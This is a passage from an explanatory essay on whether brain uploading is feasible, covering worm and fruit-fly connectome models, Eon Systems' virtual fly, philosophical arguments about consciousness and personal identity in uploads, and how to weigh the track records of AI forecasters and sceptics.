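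More recent models do better. BAAIWorm, from 2024, combines a nervous system, a body and an environment, and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and predicted their neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. In the roadmap's terms, the second model is a simulation, because it learned patterns of activity without copying what causes them.

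The failure to emulate the worm's 302 neurons in 40 years is weaker evidence than it seems against emulating the 86 billion in a human brain, because for most of that time nobody could collect the necessary data. Scientists first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and even now they can record only about half of the neurons at once. But a lack of data will not explain the failure indefinitely. The worm is transparent and cheap to keep, and researchers can now identify nearly all of its neurons in a living animal, so if emulation is possible at all, it should be possible in the worm first.

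### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers had corrected tracing errors made by software, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus and Google released a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons. Unlike the FlyWire map, it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord.

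Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the charge, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, the strength of the connection from one neuron to another is:

strength = *w* × (+1 or −1) × number of synapses

The number of synapses comes from the map. The sign shows whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and it depends on a neurotransmitter that software predicted from the microscope images. The constant *w* is the same for the entire brain, and Shiu's team found it by trial and error. All neurons in the model have the same threshold and timing.

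The model is crude, but it can make testable predictions. When the team activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread through several synapses to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis for feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in between would take part, and which of them would trigger feeding without sugar. The researchers then activated the corresponding neurons in living flies. Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that some predictions were right and others wrong.

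This is the best evidence so far that wiring reveals function. Surprisingly, one constant and a count of synapses can predict something about a real fly. But feeding is an innate response that passes through few synapses. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. A method that can identify a fly's feeding reflex from its wiring might therefore fail to recover anything a person has learned.

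### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest dense map of mouse brain, completed in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* notes that people long thought such a map impossible, so a sceptic should be careful about calling the next map impossible. But the 2025 map covers only about 0.2% of the mouse brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons.

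| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system, several times | About half |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the female's brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, with about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 mm³, with 104 neurons fully proofread | A tiny region |

A human brain has about 285 million times as many neurons as the worm and 620,000 times as many as the female fly's. The first version of the fly map took 33 person-years of proofreading. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, so nobody will map one without almost complete automation.

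Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, in 2025 prices, the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and recent maps of larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For the total to be $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about a cent. The earlier 165-fold fall took roughly forty years, and at that pace the fall to a cent would take about seventy more. However, this projection is based on only two data points, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a zebrafish larva. On the other hand, the latest AI methods have cut the most important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Advanced AI could make brain mapping much cheaper, in which case uploading would be a result of progress in AI and not its cause.

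Storing images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods could reduce this by a factor of up to 128.

Running the model might be easier, at least for simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, about the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the most advanced AI chips in 2025. Companies already own far more than that. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough, and a level 6 model would need much more of everything, but a shortage of computing power is still the weakest obstacle for a sceptic to rely on.

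### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses connect one neuron to another, but not how much current passes through them. Shiu's model gives every synapse the same strength, but many neuroscientists expect to find memories in the real strengths. Two people with the same wiring but different synaptic strengths might therefore remember different things.

Chemical signals are a separate problem. Randi's experiment showed that they can act where there is no synapse. They also change what the existing wiring does. For example, a hungry fly and a well-fed fly respond differently to sugar, even though their connectomes may be identical.

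A brain also changes constantly, and a scan captures only one moment. To keep changing as the brain would, an emulation needs the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear. Without these rules, an uploaded person might recall a childhood but forget every new conversation. The roadmap's standard for even a species-generic emulation includes the ability to learn, so such an upload would not meet it.

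One way to fill the gaps is to record more than the wiring. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue so that they can see very small structures with ordinary light, and attach labels to particular proteins. This could show which receptors a synapse has, and so how it is likely to respond.

The other approach is to infer the missing values. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the connectome and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The finished model predicted the activity of real neurons in the fly's motion pathway. However, the team needed to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was connected. To do the same for the part of a brain that stores a childhood memory, researchers would already have to know the memory.

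Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain stores memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them, including some who specialised in memory storage. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories depend primarily on the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses, but there was no clear consensus on which features, or which scale, are critical for storing a memory.

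That lack of consensus matters more for uploading than the 70.5% does, because a scanning team has to decide what resolution to use and which molecules to label before it destroys the tissue. Researchers can agree that memories are somewhere in the synapses without agreeing that a microscope can read them. Two of the three researchers who ran the survey work on preserving brains or bodies for the future, one at the European Biostasis Foundation and the other at Apex Neuroscience, so they had some interest in a favourable result, but they still published the disagreement.

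### The fruit fly that Eon Systems says it uploaded

Eon Systems released a video in March 2026 in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the company's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained in much more cautious terms how the fly worked.

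| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measurements of one female fly's brain |
| Whether each connection excites or inhibits | Software predictions from microscope images |
| The behaviour of single neurons | One simple rule, with the same values for all |
| The body | An X-ray scan of another fly |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
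| The link between brain and body | A few output neurons of more than 1,000, with settings chosen by hand |
| Vision | A separate model that hardly affected the fly's behaviour |
| Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger | Largely missing |

The brain model is Shiu's from 2024. Most of what viewers found lifelike came from the body. The brain model could signal the fly to turn, move forward or groom, but the controllers determined how its legs moved. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means the fly's realistic walking is not evidence that the brain model is accurate.

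The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, makes this criticism in detail in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). It argues that with such a capable body and such a simple environment, even a random signal could be made to look like fly behaviour. Eon could check this by shuffling the connections while keeping their number the same. If the simulated fly still found its food and groomed itself, the connectome would have contributed little.

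Readers cannot assess the 91% figure because neither of Eon's posts explains what it measures. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives a figure of 95% for Shiu's earlier model, also without describing the test. High percentages can also be easy to get. If researchers activated 100 neurons and nine of them triggered feeding, a model that always predicted no feeding would be 91% accurate.

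Independent scientists were unimpressed, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article from The Verge. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal says Eon's explanation is not enough to validate its claims. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, says the team should have compared the virtual fly with real data on clearly defined measures. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University thinks the company is not even close to capturing the full brain, since the map lacks neurotransmitters and connection strengths. The model does include both, but his objection still holds because the neurotransmitters are predicted by software and the connection strengths are based on synapse counts, so neither is measured.

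When the reporter returned with these criticisms, Andregg stood by his claim, but he agreed that the fly was not a perfect replica and said that uploading comes in different levels. That is fair, and the roadmap has levels too, but the virtual fly barely reaches the first. It has a handful of behaviours, whereas a functional emulation needs a substantial range. It is also far from an individual emulation, because it combines one fly's brain with another fly's body and has neither animal's memories or habits. Eon Systems concedes that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

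The female connectome covers only the brain, so Eon's team could not trace the neurons that move the legs. The male connectome lets anyone do so. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how, within days of the male connectome's release, hobbyists had virtual flies playing Minecraft and trading bitcoin. Mineault examined these projects and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the game Beat Saber, for instance, had trained heavily on one song and could not play others. In several projects, the maker had added so much trainable software that the connectome hardly mattered.

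### Results that should change people's minds

Sandberg and Bostrom adopted a rule from the computer scientist Nick Szabo. He wanted the designers of an untested technology to list their assumptions and propose experiments that could disprove them, but few claims about brain uploading come with such a list.

An experiment on worms, which can learn to avoid a smell, would be a good start. A laboratory could train ten worms to avoid one smell and ten to avoid another, then preserve and scan all twenty. A second team, not told how any worm was trained, would try to work out from the scans which smell each one avoided. They would get 18 or more right by guessing only about once in 5,000 attempts. At $100 a neuron, twenty worm maps would cost around $600,000. Success would be strong evidence that preserved structure can contain a readable memory. It would be weaker evidence about human memories,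 which are far more complex, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for the same result in mice.

Reading one memory is much less than running a brain. To show it had run a brain, a team would have to build a model of an individual animal and predict, before the experiment, how that animal would respond when researchers silenced particular neurons or put it in an unfamiliar situation. The model should predict that animal better than it predicts others of the same species. It should also outperform the same model with shuffled connections and an ordinary neural network trained on recordings of behaviour. If a mouse emulation passed all these tests, a sceptic would need an objection other than feasibility to reject it.

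Advocates of emulation should worry if researchers obtain the wiring, molecular data and nearly complete recordings from the same worms, and their models still cannot predict how those worms will respond. More detail might help. But if each added level of detail improved the predictions and the next level always turned out to be necessary, that would suggest the brain has no scale separation, meaning no level below which detail can be ignored. By the roadmap's own standard, emulation would then be infeasible.

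Eon's next deadline is a weaker test. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse has almost 600 times as many neurons as the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped, and current mapping projects aim for only 2% to 3% of the brain. Missing the date would count against Eon's forecasts, but hardly at all against emulation in principle. If Eon does announce a mouse emulation on time, the first question will be what test it passed.

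## Asking whether an uploaded copy would be the same person

Suppose a team emulates a woman's brain so well that the emulation remembers her childhood, tells her jokes and learns as she would. The emulation might still experience nothing, or it might have experiences but be a new person with her memories. Chalmers discussed both possibilities in his 2010 paper on the singularity, and republished that part of the paper as *Mind Uploading* (2014).

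He describes three main procedures. Destructive uploading is the usual plan of slicing and scanning a preserved brain. In gradual uploading, tiny robots each attach themselves to a neuron, learn to imitate it and replace it, until no neurons are left. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records everything in the brain without harming it, which no foreseeable technology can do.

### Whether the emulation would be conscious

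No instrument can detect consciousness, and researchers have no agreed theory of which systems have it. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think any system with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. Nobody can explain how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he knows of no difference in principle between the two that would matter.

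Chalmers's main argument uses gradual uploading. He assumes that a chip can respond to every input exactly as a neuron would. If surgeons replace a woman's neurons with such chips one at a time, she will behave just as she would have otherwise and keep saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade or stay. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could end it. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while describing colours and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. He finds this implausible too, and concludes that she would most likely stay fully conscious throughout.

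The argument is good but, as he accepts, not conclusive. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. For example, some blind patients insist that they can see. But their behaviour shows that they can't, whereas the woman with the chips would pass every eye test. No known patient is that wrong about their own experience while behaving normally.

The assumption that silicon chips could replace neurons is easier to attack. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, replied to Chalmers in *Mind uploading* (2014). IEET reports his point that neurons grow, form synapses and respond to chemicals, and that not just any material can do this. He says that whether silicon neurons could work as well as biological ones is a question for experiment. If they could not, the gradual replacement would fail before anyone had to ask whether the result was conscious.

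In a discussion with Yudkowsky, quoted in *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), Pigliucci said that a computer can simulate all the reactions of photosynthesis but will never produce sugar. Similarly, he thinks, a simulated brain need not produce consciousness. But as Chalmers says, a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet. The photosynthesis comparison therefore supports Pigliucci's view only for someone who already thinks that consciousness is more like sugar than like computing. Chalmers, by contrast, gives an argument for the opposite view.

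John Searle made a similar comparison in 1999, when he reviewed a book by Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that nobody expects a perfect simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, so nobody should expect a simulated brain to be conscious. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that he meant a "functionally equivalent" brain, not a mere simulation. Searle answered that this phrase hides the problem. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person doing sums if only the answers count, but it has none of the person's conscious thoughts.

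Searle accepted that hardware other than neurons could in principle cause consciousness, but he denied that running a program is enough to cause it. He could therefore accept that a woman with the right artificial neurons is conscious while denying that an emulation on an ordinary computer is, even if the two behaved identically. So even if the replacement argument is convincing for implants, it may not apply to software.

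Some sceptics have defended Searle with evidence that cannot support his argument. In *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories* (2013), Pigliucci wrote that the failures of AI since 1980 showed that Searle's insight was sound, and he mentioned that questions about human culture could stump Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, though he also wrote that a computer could pass Turing's test of conversing like a person without being conscious. But if failing at such tasks supports Searle, succeeding at them must count against him, and language models now answer many questions of that kind. Searle was more careful, and assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. He said that this was irrelevant to whether they would be conscious.

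### Whether it would be the same person

Even a perfect, conscious copy of someone may be a different person. If a woman had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin's death would not kill her. Philosophers call such twins qualitatively identical, because they have the same qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them.

Chalmers gives one argument for pessimism about survival and another for optimism. In the pessimistic one, a scan of Dave creates an upload, DigiDave, and leaves the original, BioDave, alive. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how he could become Dave when BioDave is destroyed. Pigliucci argues similarly and concludes that destructive uploading is suicide. IEET objects that Pigliucci adds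 nothing to Chalmers here and ignores gradual uploading.

The optimistic argument is based on gradual uploading, in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. It seems absurd that any one of these operations could turn him into someone else, so the entirely artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. The surgeons could then work faster and finish in hours, minutes or seconds. It is hard to find a speed at which the procedure starts to kill him, so he should also survive if they replace the whole brain at once.

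The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument contains a mistake. The optimistic argument relies on many small steps, but changes too small to notice can still add up to a change of identity. *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013) describes a portrait of one man that changes imperceptibly into a portrait of another. Nobody can say when it stops being a picture of the first man, but it does stop. The example does not show that Dave dies, because the portrait loses the man's features, while Dave keeps all his memories and habits.

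Chalmers thinks a pessimist does better to reject the last step, from fast replacement to instant replacement. A ship whose owners replace its planks over the years seems to remain the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new one. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends this position by appeal to immanent causation, which roughly means that a thing's earlier states directly cause its later ones. This holds for a brain throughout gradual replacement, but in a scan, a machine and a data file come between the brain's states and the copy's. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading.

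Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, doubt that anyone would survive uploading, even if it were gradual. They argue that objects normally follow a continuous path through space, whereas an uploaded person might be in Australia one moment and in an American computer the next. Chalmers replied that universities and databases can move without passing through the places in between. His examples refute a rule about all objects, but a person may be more like a chair, which does have to pass through those places, than a university. Schneider and Corabi argue that gradual uploading involves the same jump when the computer assembles the data. Chalmers seems right that there is no such moment if each chip joins a brain that is already working.

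Philosophers disagree on this question, and many are undecided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Another 31% said the person would die.

### Two ways to avoid the choice

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, asked whether identity is what we should care about. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories. The two patients are different people, so they cannot both be identical to the one who went into surgery. Yet it would be strange to call this death, since the original person would seem to have survived if only one transplant had succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, a relation one person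 can have to two successors. It holds when later memories, beliefs and intentions grow out of earlier ones in the right way.

The philosopher Pete Mandik suggests that a mind is abstract, like the story of a novel, which remains one story however many copies are printed. Susan Schneider disagrees in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* (2018), which she and Mandik wrote together. She objects that abstract things never change or cause anything, whereas minds do both. She thinks that a mind is at most a running program, which is a physical thing in a particular place. Her objection is serious because Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract.

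### An hour between the scan and the death

The theories are easiest to compare in a borderline case between destructive and non-destructive uploading. Anna is dying. At noon a scanner records her brain without harming it, and a computer in another city starts the emulation at once. Anna stays awake in hospital, phones her brother, and dies at one o'clock. The emulation remembers everything up to noon but not the call.

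| Theory | What happened to Anna | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A person is a living brain or organism. | She died, and the emulation is someone else. | Gradual uploading also kills, though nobody could notice when. |
| A person lasts only as long as one stream of consciousness. | She died, because her stream ended in the hospital. | A general anaesthetic seems to kill people too. |
| A person is anyone psychologically continuous with her. | She was both the patient and the emulation, and she is still alive. | The patient and the emulation were one person, though only one of them made the call. |
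| A person continues as whoever is most closely related to her earlier self. | She was the patient until one o'clock. After that, the theory could go either way. | Whether the emulation is Anna depends on events in a distant hospital. |
| A mind is abstract, like a story. | Her mind survived the loss of one copy. | Abstract things do not change, but Anna did. |
| Continuity matters and identity does not. | She lost an hour of memories and little else of importance. | Her fear of dying was mostly a mistake. |
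| Identity is a further fact, beyond all physical and psychological facts. | She either survived or did not. | Nobody could ever find out which. |

The hour when Anna and her emulation both existed is a particular problem for the theory of the closest successor. If Anna had died at noon, the emulation would have been her closest successor, so she would have survived. Because she lived until one, an advocate of the theory must say either that the extra hour prevented her from surviving, or that the emulation became Anna at one o'clock although nothing inside it changed.

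Nobody believes that a stranger wakes up after surgeons cool a patient's brain into inactivity for an operation. Wiley (2019) uses medical cases to argue that survival cannot require an unbroken stream of consciousness. A defender of the stream theory can meet part of this objection by replying that a cooled brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, which Anna's brain lost for good. But then survival depends largely on the physical brain, and the theory becomes hard to distinguish from the biological one.

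Parfit's followers can compare Anna's lost hour to an evening that a drug wipes from someone's memory. We don't think a person who forgets an evening has died. The comparison is comforting before the scan, when Anna can look forward to waking up in the computer much as she looks forward to waking up tomorrow. It is less comforting at half past twelve, when the Anna in the hospital has only half an hour to live and the emulation has already started living separately.

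Some philosophers who doubt that uploading could move a person to a computer still take Parfit's suggestion seriously. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, questions whether merely transferring information could move a person, but also asks whether uploading might be just as good for us anyway. Weber (2025), in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism*, goes further, arguing that one person could plausibly become several distinct people.

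Only the simple version of psychological continuity looks contradictory, since it implies that two people with different experiences are the same person. The other views lead to conclusions that most people dislike, and people differ about which one they dislike least.

### What evidence could and could not decide

Experiments could show whether artificial neurons can do the work of real ones. Surgeons might replace a small part of a patient's visual system and ask what she sees. Schneider and Mandik expect that if silicon could not support consciousness, patients would report losses or behave oddly. Years of such failures would be some evidence that silicon is unsuitable, although the engineers might have left something out. For anyone who shares Schneider and Mandik's expectation, success would be evidence that silicon can support consciousness, but it would not persuade someone who thinks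 an unconscious replacement could produce exactly the same reports.

Researchers could check whether an emulation of a person, Anna, has her memories, character and skills. On most psychological theories, an emulation without them would not be Anna. But a biological theorist would say that Anna was dead even if the emulation had them all, and would not be wrong about any of the facts.

Asking the emulation would not settle whether it is Anna. An accurate copy would have her memories and her habit of calling herself Anna, so it would probably say that the procedure had worked and that it felt like the same person. It would say this whether Anna had survived or a new person had taken her place, and even if it felt nothing. Because the answer is equally likely in each case (a likelihood ratio of one), it should not change anyone's mind. If the emulation denied being Anna, that would mainly suggest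 a bad copy.

The original's testimony is no better as evidence. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider and Mandik discuss, a man wakes up after a non-destructive upload and is astonished to find himself still in his old body. This doesn't show that the transfer failed. He would wake up there on Parfit's view and on Mandik's as well, because neither implies that the original stops having experiences.

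Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who uploaded gradually, most will believe that uploading preserves consciousness and the person. He is probably right that they will believe this, but their belief would rest largely on behaviour that both sides of the debate expect from uploads. Mandik adds that minds willing to copy themselves will leave more copies than cautious ones, so a world full of uploads would contain many believers in uploading even if every original had died.

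The uncertainty matters more for a healthy person than for someone like Anna. She was dying anyway and the scan did her no harm, so she lost nothing even if the emulation was a stranger. A healthy person who chose destructive uploading would risk decades of life on a question that no known experiment could answer.

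## Weighing the track records and interests of advocates and sceptics

When arguments don't settle the question, people often decide whom to believe by looking at the speakers' track records and interests. Critics of the singularity point to Kurzweil's failed predictions and to the money that AI companies make from grand claims. Advocates reply that sceptics have been wrong about AI for years and don't like to admit it. Such points can be evidence, but people often raise them instead of answering an argument.

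### When a record or a motive is evidence

People's track records and motives matter when outsiders can't check their claims. When Anthropic's staff say that an unreleased model makes them 12 times as productive, outsiders have to rely on the staff's judgement and honesty. But anyone can check the algebra of a growth model, so it makes no difference whether its author owns shares in an AI company.

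A likelihood ratio shows how much a speaker's interests and track record matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would announce that AI had begun to improve itself if it had, and a 60% chance if it hadn't, because the news attracts investors either way. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who thought the claim 10% likely should now think it about 14% likely. Now suppose the announcement comes from a critic who has denied the possibility for ten years, and who would have a 50% chance of making it if it were true and a 5% chance if it were false. The ratio is 10, so the same person should now think the claim about 53% likely. The executive's motive makes the announcement weak evidence, but it isn't a reason to think the claim is false.

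A good track record is useful only if the new question resembles the old ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on research showing that experts judge best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and on problems they can break into parts. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 2050 may never find out. Years of building AI systems therefore do not necessarily make a person good at predicting when the next big step will come.

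### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than almost any other advocate. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as entirely or essentially correct.

Thirty-four outside volunteers later graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Twenty-four of them assessed the whole list, and the group made 3,078 judgements in total. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. He had expected, for example, that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images good enough to make people think the caller was in the room.

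The two scores cover different years, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to Kurzweil grading himself generously. The outside graders found his 2019 predictions considerably less accurate than those for 2009. The method of grading also makes a large difference. Suppose a prediction has five parts and four come true. A strict grader marks it false, a lenient one marks it weakly true, and one who grades each part separately gives it 80%. Readers who discussed *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier outside grading, pointed out that Kurzweil and his graders divided the text into predictions differently. They also noted that a sentence such as "computers do X" could mean that computers always, usually or sometimes do it.

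It would help to know how the same graders would have scored other people's predictions from the same period. The fewer other people expected those things to happen, the more impressive a score of 24% would be.

One reader thought that Kurzweil had overestimated change mainly in hardware and biology, and that his software predictions had been much better. If so, his record is a stronger reason to doubt his prediction of brain-scanning robots than to doubt self-improving AI. The deadline for his best-known AI prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, has not yet passed.

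### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns among forecasters in general. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the year itself when a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance. He had to use his judgement to assign a year to phrases such as "during this century".

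The predictions often differed by more than fifty years. About a third of those the paper attributed to experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The paper also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which sceptics found very useful.

That conclusion was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. The paper had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument (Grace, 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala accepted the correction and observed that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data (Sotala, 2016, *Error in Armstrong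 and Sotala 2012*).

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. People who worked on AGI were the most optimistic, though the table does not show which group was right. They may have known more, or optimists may have chosen to work on AGI.

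The paper's comparison with past failures is also weak. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had put AI about as far ahead as the newer predictions did. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date for AI was less than 42 years away, so the failed predictions had to be short-range, whether or not forecasters in general were biased towards short dates.

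### Predicting one's own rescue

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds. She compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Brooks, also at MIT, recalled that the years matched in every case. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Under this law, people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest point when they could still live to see it.

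The evidence for this law is an anecdote about a small group of colleagues. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the author's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that point, about 17% would have fallen within the same five years of it.

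The larger test failed to confirm the law, but it used predictions of human-level AI, whereas Maes had asked about uploading. Someone who expects human-level AI may not want to be uploaded. A better test would collect uploading predictions from people of different ages. If the law is right, sixty-year-olds should give dates about thirty years earlier than thirty-year-olds. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so he is a poor fit for Maes's rule of seventy, though he hopes medicine will keep him alive much longer than that.

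Even if the predicted dates for uploading were shown to depend on when the predictors were born instead of on progress in neuroscience, uploading could still be possible. In that case, we should ignore the dates and judge its prospects by how well brains have been mapped.

### The sceptics' record

Cautious experts have often been wrong about AI too. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. One surprise proves little, but in 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to discount experts who expect slow progress on benchmarks,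 but a weaker reason to discount those who expect slow economic change, because AI systems that score well on tests may still take a long time to affect the economy.

Other sceptical forecasts have held. In a survey from the 1970s, most computer scientists thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The survey included about ten times as many people as had made the famous early predictions, so it is misleading to judge the field by those who made bold public claims. In April 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, and that deadline has passed without a system that meets his standard. Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025.

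It is easy to be right by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen this year. If the true chance of a singularity were 3% a year, a sceptic who said "not this year" ten years in a row would have a 74% chance of being right every time. If a singularity were impossible, the chance would be 100%. Ten correct forecasts therefore favour impossibility over a 3% annual chance by a ratio of only 1.36.

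A sceptic learns more by making dated predictions about what will happen as well as what won't. Brooks did this on 1 January 2018, when he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual reviews of them. He grades himself, as Kurzweil did, but anyone can compare each grade with the original prediction and its date.

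*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applies the same tools to Kurzweil's predictions and to Dreyfus's and Searle's criticisms of AI. This treats both sides more fairly than the usual practice of comparing opponents' worst forecasts with one's own best.

A good short-term record does not settle the long-term question either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded forecasts of benchmarks and other results for 2025. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree largely about what happens after the benchmarks improve. They could make identical forecasts for next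 year's scores, and those scores would then not be evidence for either view over the other.

### What surveys can show

Surveying experts avoids relying on the most vocal ones, but the result depends on the question they are asked. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

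AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | If most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that be? | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

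The two AI Impacts dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Either respondents did not take "every task" literally, or the question about occupations made them think of obstacles that the other question did not. Someone who quotes only one date leaves out the other answer from the same survey.

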